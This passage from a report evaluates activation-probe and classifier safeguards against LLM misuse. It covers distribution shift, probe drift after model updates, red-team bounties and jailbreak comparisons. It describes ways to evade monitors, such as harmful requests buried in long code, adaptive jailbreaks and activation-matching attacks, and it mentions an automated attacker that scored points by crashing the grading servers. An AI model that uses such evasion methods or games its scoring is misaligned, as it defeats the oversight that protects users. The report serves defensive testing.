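|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard negatives over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |

The test set also had attacks in disguise, which are a form of red teaming.

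Even the ordinary short prompts differed between sets. The training prompts came from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts came from another. Each threshold was set on general chat that included no programming, but the false alarms came from test prompts that were all programming requests, which look more like cyberattacks.

The hard negatives resemble attacks even more closely. One is a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software, and others are requests for a security review of the user's own code. The multi-turn versions are synthetic conversations that develop like an attack but never become malicious.

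The team made each long prompt by taking a short coding request, having Gemini recall related GitHub repositories, and adding the repositories' code before or after the request until the prompt neared Gemini's length limit. For attacks, they put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They removed 1,711 of the resulting 2,147 long attacks because the requests matched short prompts in the training data, and a probe that recognised those requests could have seemed good at handling long prompts.

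### Results by kind of shift

The table gives error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text. The last probe is the only one trained on long prompts.

| Test set | Mean linear | Attention | Selected (rolling means) | Attention, long training | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misses** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 9.40% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 1.34% | 6.06% |
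| Attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 29.34% | 13.51% |
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 1.17% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 7.04% | 14.09% |
| Hard negatives over several turns | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 4.92% | 19.67% |

The first three probes would have looked fairly similar if tested only on short attacks. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks and the attention probe missed 87.88%, because the rest of the prompt diluted the signal. The selected probe, which keeps only its highest-scoring window, missed 3.03%.

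Nearly all the published miss rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, so the selected probe's 3.03% apparently means it missed seven of 231 attacks. Its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%, and the range is wider if the same request appears at several positions. Even so, the difference between its miss rate and the attention probe's is far too large to be chance.

Including a kind of prompt in training doesn't guarantee good results on it. The selected probe was trained on some multi-turn attacks but still missed them three times as often as short ones. They made up only 41 of its 3,175 training examples, and a harmful purpose that emerges over several turns may never show up within ten consecutive tokens.

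A low miss rate can also be misleading without the false alarm rate. The exponential moving average probe missed 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, about a fifth of the selected probe's rate. But it flagged 75.41% of the harmless security conversations, so it had mostly learned to detect security as a topic. Without those conversations in the test, it would have looked like the better probe.

No method was best on all nine test sets. At least six classifiers led on one or more sets, and some led only because they flagged inputs so often. Text classifiers also had trouble with distribution shifts. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones.

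### Why long prompts cost more in training than in testing

Training on long prompts fixed most of the attention probe's problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations take up so much memory. If Gemini had 8,192 activations per token at the chosen layer, like Llama-3.3-70B, and each took two bytes, a 900,000-token prompt would fill almost 15 gigabytes, and 800 such prompts would fill about 12 terabytes. Training goes through the data repeatedly, so the program has to keep moving activations between the accelerators and slower memory. Kramár and colleagues had to write their own loading software to make this workable.

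A test needs to score each prompt only once. The team divided the scoring of its long test prompts among many ordinary processors. A developer without enough compute to train on long prompts can therefore still test on them, and the results above are a strong reason to do so.

A developer who trains a probe on long prompts has to repeat the more demanding training whenever a change in the model forces a retrain. Good results on long prompts also no longer show how well the probe works on unfamiliar input. To test that, the developer has to keep some other kind of prompt out of the training data.

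### Probes that carried over from synthetic data

McKenzie and colleagues presented more encouraging results at NeurIPS 2025. They trained their probes for detecting high-stakes messages only on messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they asked the model directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on certain words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

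Although the probes were trained only on synthetic text, they reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical records, mental-health data and conversations with AI agents that use tools. People wrote five of the six datasets.

This is less at odds with the Gemini results than it seems. Despite its high AUROC, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false alarm rate of 1%, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models they tried could be used alone where false alarms affect users directly.

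The test cases were also clearer. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each one from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded any it rated from 4 to 7 or marked as uncertain, whereas Kramár and colleagues looked for borderline cases. Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, some of the success may reflect its particular criteria for high stakes, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

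The biggest difference is probably where the evidence appears. It was often spread over the whole conversation in McKenzie and colleagues' much shorter texts, but in Google's long attacks the harmful request was a tiny part of a prompt filled with related code. When McKenzie and colleagues wrote similar prompts by hand, their probe had the same weakness. Its scores could fall when a harmful request followed a harmless one, as in a prompt that asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

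Their study also suggests a remedy that needs little data. Further training on just 32 labelled examples from the target dataset, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best language model. The synthetic data still helped even with 256 real examples. An operator can easily collect harmless examples from a new product, but real attacks on it may take months to appear.

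### When the monitored model changes

Fine-tuning the model can also cause a shift, because it changes the activations that the probe reads. This produces no visible error, because the probe still receives a list of the right length and returns a number between 0 and 1.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often updating a model spoils a probe. Duan trained linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The four kinds of probe were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then froze the probes, changed the models in 12 ways, and scored the same held-out prompts again. With six layers and five training runs per probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

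Five of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The others were fine-tunes. Some used LoRA adapters for general instructions, safety or privacy, and Duan tested each of these both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. Another fine-tune, for safety, used QLoRA, which trains the adapter on a quantized model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
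|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA adapter | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA adapter | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization did little harm to the probes, while fine-tuning often did a lot. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for requests to refuse. The personal-information probes were also the weakest before the updates, and two of the fine-tunes directly changed how the model handles personal information.

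These percentages don't give the chance that a deployed probe will fail. The 240 QLoRA comparisons cover only eight combinations of model and monitoring task, repeated over layers and training runs, so they are much less informative than 240 independent tests. The percentages also count all six layers equally, whereas an operator would pick the layer where the probe works best.

The ranking of the tasks may not hold elsewhere either. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* followed Duan's setup with refusal fine-tunes of Qwen models and probes trained on XSTest, the prompts Duan used for requests to refuse. Standard probes lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 AUROC points under LoRA, according to *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. In Duan's study, at most about 12% of the comparisons for the refusal task showed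 a loss of five points or more after fine-tuning.

### Predicting and repairing the loss

Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only facts available before testing the updated model. These included the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original AUROC and the distance between the two classes of activations. Duan evaluated the predictions using the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses, which is 1 if the predictions rank every case correctly and 0 if the predicted and actual rankings are unrelated.

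For a family of updates left out of the training data, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a lookup table of past averages. For a model left out of the training data, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, and the improvement fell short of the margin Duan had set in advance. A prediction like this could help a company with hundreds of customised models decide which probes to check first. It has little use for an operator with only a few probes, since running stored prompts through the new model is easy and measures the result directly.

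Most of the lost accuracy was recoverable. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models regained a median of 98% of what the frozen ones had lost, so the models still represented the difference between the classes, but in a somewhat different direction. That makes a repair without new labels possible. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model and fitted a matrix $A$ that turns the new activations $x'$ back into something close to the old ones:

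$$A\,x' \approx x$$

The frozen probe then scores $A\,x'$ instead of $x'$. In a test with 216 cases, 105 needed no repair, and this method repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. But recovery was often almost complete. Probes for personal information, which originally scored 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. When Duan shuffled the pairs of old and new activations before fitting the matrix, the probes got much worse, so the repair depends on matching the two models' activations prompt by prompt.

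### A threshold can fail while the ranking survives

All of Duan's pass marks concern AUROC, but a deployed system's performance also depends on its threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested how a threshold set for 1% false alarms performs after the model changes. The table shows the two most extreme results at that setting, both from versions of Mistral-7B but on different prompt collections.

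| Update | False alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to instruction-tuned model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Instruction-tuned v0.1 to v0.2 | Down by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

After the first update, the probe flagged 15 times as many harmless prompts as before. After the second, it missed almost two thirds of the harmful ones. Checking AUROC would not have raised concern in either case.

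A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the raw scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The false alarm rate at threshold $\tau$ is then

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - \mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean gives 1%. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and the rate becomes 15%. AUROC stays exactly the same, because the harmful prompts have moved up by the same amount.

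The researchers turned this formula into a check that needs no new labels. It uses the mean and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts, before and after the update, to estimate how much the false alarm rate has changed. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the check flagged 92% of those in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of them. The check cleared 90% of the remaining combinations.

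Such large changes may be less common in ordinary product updates. In the first part of the study, where most updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second part, which mostly compared successive instruction-tuned models, it doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The two parts also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not fully explain the difference.

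The size of an update was a poor predictor of its effect on the false alarm rate. Fine-tuning on safety data changed the rate much more than fine-tuning on general instructions, and the largest changes came after the shortest runs, which lasted 25 steps. Each of these runs used a single seed, but the result is a concern for developers, who often release small safety updates quickly.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a similar split between ranking and threshold. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one instruction-tuned and one trained for reasoning on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

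The rotation has only a small effect on the probe's performance. If the two classes form equal round clouds, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The actual loss was smaller, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

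With their default threshold, the original probes raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. When the same probes were used on the reasoning models with the same threshold, the rate was 38% to 68%.

Differences in how the probes read the model may partly explain why Tsatsos saw little loss in AUROC while Duan saw a large one. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe and averaged over the last eight tokens. Duan counted six fixed layers equally and read only the last token, where the model is about to start its answer and where fine-tuning may change the activations most. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

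The remedy depends on which of the two has failed. If only the threshold is off, an engineer can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, this brought the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target in every case tried. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost detection, however. After the first update in the table, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts with the reset threshold, down from 39.6% on the old model.

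Duan's matrix repair, by contrast, restores the ranking but doesn't reliably restore the false alarm rate at the old threshold. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one common way of fitting the matrix, and in 13 of 27 with another. An engineer who uses the repair should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

A probe that describes each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples may need less repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* found that such probes held up better than standard ones after fine-tuning and could also be transferred to a different model. Transferring them is risky, however. A probe for unsafe answers had a mean AUROC of 0.95 on the models it was trained on and 0.86 on others in the same group, but only 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B. The last two figures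 are very uncertain because those models gave few unsafe answers.

### A test matrix

Each kind of shift can increase false alarms, misses or both, so each needs a test for both.

| What changes | Test for false alarms | Test for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Longer prompts | Ordinary requests with long files attached | The same attacks at the start, middle and end of long files |
| More turns | Conversations on risky subjects that stay harmless | Conversations that become harmful only late |
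| Closer lookalikes | Expert-written harmless questions in the same field | Attacks in the same professional language |
| New product or user group | Recent traffic from that product | Known attacks rewritten in that product's format |
| Fine-tuned or replaced model | All the harmless sets above, run through the new model | All the attack sets above, run through the new model |
| Quantized model | A sample of each harmless set | A sample of each attack set |

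Every box needs its own limit, because an average over all of them can hide a complete failure in one. The rows can also combine. For example, a new coding product may bring longer prompts, more turns and a newly fine-tuned model at once. Testing every combination would take too many cases, so it makes sense to test the ones the next release will create.

Safe prompts that sound alarming deserve particular attention after a model update. At one middle layer, a probe flagged 5% of them on Mistral's base model and 48% on the instruction-tuned version. A test on ordinary chat alone could have missed much of that increase.

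### When to test again

Any change to the model's weights, including a small adapter or a short safety fine-tune, should lead to a retest before release. A change to the system prompt or the conversation template should too, because both affect what the model reads. Quantization alone needs only a spot check. A longer maximum prompt, a new product or a new group of users calls for running the matching rows of the matrix, even if the model stays the same.

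The retest can proceed in this order:

1. Run the stored harmless prompts through the new model with the old probe and threshold, and count the false alarms.
2. Run the stored attacks through it in the same way, and count the misses.
3. If the false alarm rate has moved, reset the threshold on harmless prompts and count the misses again.
4. If the probe still misses too many attacks, realign or retrain it, set a new threshold and repeat the whole matrix.

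The first step takes more prompts than the research suggests. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, about ten of 1,000 stored prompts should set off an alarm, which is enough to notice a large change. At 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's system refused queries, it would take 20,000 prompts to get ten alarms. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic, or the new threshold will be set for outdated traffic.

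A probe that monitors answers needs an extra testing step, since the new model will write different answers from the old one. Testers can isolate the change in activations by having the new model read the old, labelled answers. They also have to collect and label some of the new model's own answers, because the probe will score those in use.

An operator who rents a model from another company may not hear about an update, but can watch for one by scoring the same few hundred prompts every day. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, moving an unchanged model to a different type of graphics processor altered the false alarm rate by less than 0.3% of its value. So if the daily scores move noticeably, the model or its prompt format has probably changed, and the operator should start the retest then.

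## Red teaming and outside review before release

Red teaming tests a safeguard against attackers who look for prompts that a probe misses and keep using the ones that work. Experts, bug bounty hunters or programs play the attacker. A probe can also weaken without an attack, when prompts get longer or the model is updated.

### Why a low average error isn't enough

A fixed test set measures an average. If $m(x)$ is the chance that the system misses attack $x$, and $D$ is the testers' collection of attacks, the miss rate is

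$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,m(x)\,]$$

An attacker is more interested in

$$\max_{x \in A}\, m(x)$$

where $A$ contains every attack that person could devise. A system can have a very low average and still miss one particular attack every time.

An attacker may not need long to find a jailbreak that evades a probe. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.41% of attacks altered with known jailbreaks. If each jailbreak had an independent 2.41% chance of evading the probe, an attacker who tried 50 would have a 70% chance of finding at least one that did. The attacker could then reuse it, and the probe might miss nearly all of that person's requests.

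Fixed sets of test prompts also go out of date. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on published jailbreak prompts, which worked against some earlier model when they came out. It calls for testing with attackers, including humans, who adapt to the defence.

Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker adapts to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On a small Qwen model, fixed attacks rarely succeeded against the defences that stopped them best, but attackers who could see the results and revise their attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against those same defences.

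Defences that work on activations can also fail against new attacks. Zou and colleagues' representation rerouting cut the average attack success rate to 3.8% in its first tests. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler later made three changes to one of the original attacks and succeeded 100% of the time against both released models. Bailey and colleagues obtained harmful answers while keeping the activations close to those of harmless text. These attackers had access to the models' weights, which customers of Claude or Gemini don't have. Their results show that attackers can mislead a monitor that reads activations, but not how easily someone could do so with prompts alone.

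### Anthropic's bounty programme

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports human red teaming of four systems, only the last of which uses a probe. Participants received access to a guarded Claude model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their task was to find one strategy that produced detailed answers to all eight.

To grade the red-teamers' answers, Anthropic collected responses from a model without safeguards. Language models turned these responses into a list of criteria for each question and checked the red-teamers' answers against it. The cut-off for harm was half the unguarded model's score. Anthropic called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

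The top bounty was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the rewards for attacks that worked on all the questions and cut them for attacks that worked on fewer. It also added a 5% bonus for each answer that was at least three quarters as detailed as the unguarded model's answer.

The campaigns differed in size, so Anthropic compares systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The table uses rates per million, which are easier to read.

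| System | Uses a probe? | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | No | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single classifier that reads both | No | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | No | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | Yes | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

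The query counts include only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out people who were using the access for something else. The rate of vulnerabilities per query therefore depends slightly on how strict the classifier is. A stricter classifier pushes more users over the 5% line, which adds their queries to the total and lowers the rate even if the number of vulnerabilities stays the same.

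### How much the counts show

The intervals in the last column are not from the paper. They assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If testers find $k$ vulnerabilities, the upper limit is the expected number $\lambda_U$ at which finding $k$ or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda_U}\,\lambda_U^{\,j}}{j!} = 0.025$$

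The lower limit is the expected number at which finding $k$ or more would be equally unlikely. For 13 vulnerabilities the limits are 6.9 and 22.2, and for two they are 0.24 and 7.2. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the intervals in the table.

Anthropic concludes that the single classifier was substantially more robust than the older pair. But the interval for the single classifier covers almost all of the pair's, so the classifier may have been several times better or no better.

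Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so a direct test is fairer. If the two systems were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 75% chance of being in the older one, because it received 75% of the queries. The older system would then have had 13 or more about a quarter of the time. A test would need roughly two million queries on each system for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 18.7 to 8.8 vulnerabilities per million queries.

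The evidence that the probe helped is even weaker. If the production system and the text-only cascade were equally robust, a split of five to one, or one more favourable to the production system, would occur about half the time.

Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest system, there would be about a 4.5% chance of a result this favourable. This is some evidence of progress since the first design, though grouping the systems after seeing the results makes it less convincing.

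These intervals understate the uncertainty because queries aren't independent attempts. One person may spend days refining one strategy, and a few skilled people may account for most of the successes. The systems also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doesn't think this affected the first comparison much, since robustness depended mainly on the classifier in earlier work.

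Anthropic also changed the protocol before testing the cascade, replacing four of the eight questions and giving participants sample questions with their grading criteria. The samples and criteria probably made attacks easier to develop, but the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged people from submitting them.

Anthropic also points out that the one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, the longest time to a first discovery among the four systems. However, the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

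### What "none found" supports

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system and found no universal jailbreak. For this result, the paper counts a jailbreak as universal only if it gets the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one vulnerability found in the production system worked on at least six of the eight, so it would arguably qualify under this looser definition.

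Even under the stricter definition, finding none isn't very surprising. Red-teamers found four such attacks on the oldest system in 695,000 queries. At that rate, they would find 1.1 on average in 198,000 queries, and none about a third of the time.

The $3/n$ rule for error rates also gives an upper limit on the rate of discoveries per hour. Finding nothing in 1,736 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. At that upper limit, fifteen similar people working full time would find one in about a week. The calculation assumes steady progress, but real attackers may learn from their failures and speed up.

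A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks, as happened with the text-only cascade. Participants submitted 569,000 queries to it, almost three times as many as to the production system, and as with that system, they found no attack that answered all eight questions. A footnote discloses that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no comparable expert result for the production system.

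The bounty results do support the narrower claim that people with these skills, tools and rewards didn't break the system in the time they had. An attacker of similar ability would probably need considerable time too, and many would give up. The results are much weaker evidence of how the system would hold up against a well-funded team with its own software.

An attack that gets past the safeguards may also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic tested two attacks of the kind that had defeated the oldest system, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This protection may not last. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research in which the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

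Testers should attack the complete system that users will interact with, because faults outside the classifier can also let attacks through. Anthropic found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could act as effective jailbreaks. If a configuration error routes some requests around a probe, the probe can't flag them, however accurate it is.

### Automated red teaming at Google

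Programs can attack a safeguard far more often than people can, and can repeat the attacks after every update. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite cyberattack requests to get them past the monitor. They counted an attempt as successful only if the monitor missed it and the target model's answer was at least as harmful as an unsafeguarded Gemini's answer to the original request. Without the second condition, a rewrite that had become harmless would have counted as a successful attack.

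The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 test cases (42.46%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 89 (20.65%), a gap far too large to be due to chance. Another probe missed only 3.94% but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts.

Although the team calls this dataset "adaptive red teaming", the attacking model had just one try at each request and no feedback. An earlier version had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The researchers ran it 20 times on each of 100 requests and compared it with simply repeating the first turn. If $M$ of the $N$ first turns succeeded, the chance of at least one success in $T$ independent repeats is

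$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{N}\right)^{T}$$

Repeating independent attempts worked better than giving the attacking model feedback for every number of turns above one. With a 20% success rate on each request, for example, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 89% of the time. The team then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, but the feedback still didn't help. Showing the model successes and failures from other runs gave a negligible advantage over repetition.

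The 42% miss rate was measured against a fairly weak attacker, so these results reflect the attacking program as much as the probe. The program is a poor substitute for a skilled attacker because it can't benefit from feedback, whereas a person who learns that an attempt has failed can usually do something more useful than start again.

Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes earned points by crashing the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing answer as a success. The team fixed this by counting missing answers as failures. A tester who looks only at the final success rate could easily overlook such a fault.

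Kramár and colleagues accept that their techniques do little against adaptive attacks and cite *The Attacker Moves Second* as arguing that reducing the success rate of such attacks is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

### A probe as one layer among several

A reasonable reply is that nobody proposes to rely on the probe alone, and an attack may also have to get past the model's own refusals and a text classifier. Timm and colleagues recommend activation monitors as one layer of such a defence, which they compare to an aeroplane that can still land if one engine fails. They think these monitors can often be harder to get past than text filters because they depend on the model's own understanding of what it is writing.

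Google's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit if both the probe and Flash screened every rewritten attack and either could block it. If their misses were independent, about 9% of the attacks (42.46% × 20.65%) would get through. If the probe also missed every attack that Flash missed, 20.65% would get through, and the probe would add nothing.

In the independent case, an attacker would need about 11 tries on average, compared with about five against Flash alone. The search would take longer but could still succeed. Google's actual cascade would also do worse than this calculation suggests, because prompts that the probe scores very low never reach Flash.

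An operator that monitors accounts can make a long search for a working attack riskier, because someone who fails hundreds of times sets off hundreds of alarms and can have their account suspended. Bounty hunters can keep failing without that risk, so in this respect their results may overstate what a real attacker could do.

The reply is a sound defence of using probes, but it also means developers have to red-team all the layers together, because a low miss rate for each layer doesn't show how many attacks get past all of them.

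### Outside testers and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 includes results from several groups of testers, which illustrate how much test results depend on who attacks. The cyber safeguards use the two-stage design of the earlier production system. Anthropic expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts but did not expect them to be unbreakable.

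| Testers | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on a single task |
| Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Harmful answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier attack, and about five days on another method | One exploit task completed, and some simpler ones; no universal jailbreak |
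| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

Another outside partner tested the launch version of Fable 5 with 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests. The UK institute also attacked the launch version and got answers to single cyberattack questions within hours. The partner's result therefore mainly shows that the safeguards could handle published attacks.

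The institute called its findings interim. When Fable 5 came out, the institute was still testing and had not reliably completed long attacks. It also warned that the time its team needed doesn't measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. This warning applies to most reports of red-teaming hours, since part of that time often goes into building tools that make the next attack faster.

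Most of the 100,000 bounty attempts did not test the probe that Anthropic was about to release. Participants in the public bounty attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which had the same text classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, trained on the same data and Opus 4.8's activations. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems are similar but not identical. The private bounty did test Fable 5, but with a fiftieth as many attempts.

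Bounty participants also had no programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back, completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 73% on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with their usual safeguards. This is a large improvement, but Anthropic had also trained the classifiers on attacks from internal automated red-teamers, so the classifiers may do better against this attacker than against an unfamiliar one.

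Testing continued after the release. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on July 1 that a jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier now blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". The figure shows that Anthropic could repair a known weakness quickly, but it again covers only known attacks and doesn't measure how long the next one would take to find.

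### A minimum standard for safeguards

Developers choose what to test and what to publish, so outside comparisons are valuable. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested flagship models from four companies with the same set of attacks. They assembled 67 publicly known or adapted techniques, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

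The researchers counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-made attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise raised the share of attacks that worked from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

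The two zeros are good results, but many combinations could still work. No successes in 1,000 random draws means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations work. In a space of 100 million, that could be as many as 300,000. The automatic grader also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample labelled by people, so the true counts may be somewhat higher for every model.

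Timm and colleagues' minimum standard requires models to resist readily available attacks. They say a model that meets it may still be insecure, but failing it shows the developer hasn't used known defences well. They didn't test attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them across so many combinations would have been too expensive. Passing is therefore a sensible condition for release, but not sufficient evidence of safety.

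The comparison can't show how much activation probes contribute. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose activation classifiers, and neither of their models failed. Google has also put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro failed often. The researchers saw only the final answers, so they couldn't tell whether a probe was running or which layer had blocked an attack.

### What system cards disclose and leave out

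Fable 5's system card describes the design of the model's trigger in fair detail. It explains that the probe's result still affects the outcome after the second classifier has run, and that the training data emphasised long agent tasks. It also states the main weaknesses of the bounty tests.

The card's account of the cyber safeguards doesn't give the probe's own miss rate or false alarm rate, or the share of traffic it escalates. There is good reason to withhold the exact threshold, since publishing it could help attackers. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* gave the escalation rate for an earlier system and the formula that combines the two scores, so the risk of helping attackers can't easily explain all the omissions.

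Timing is another gap. Anthropic ran the safeguards on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build working attacks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the attack the model had completed by then, which would be more informative than a more precise detection rate.

Readers also can't tell how much of the robustness comes from the probe. A developer could find out by having comparable red teams attack two versions of the system, the complete one and one without the probe, in which the text classifier screens everything. This comparison would take a lot of effort, since Anthropic's earlier systems were hard to tell apart even after hundreds of thousands of queries. It would be easier to publish the probe and classifier scores for every successful attack, along with where each one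 failed.

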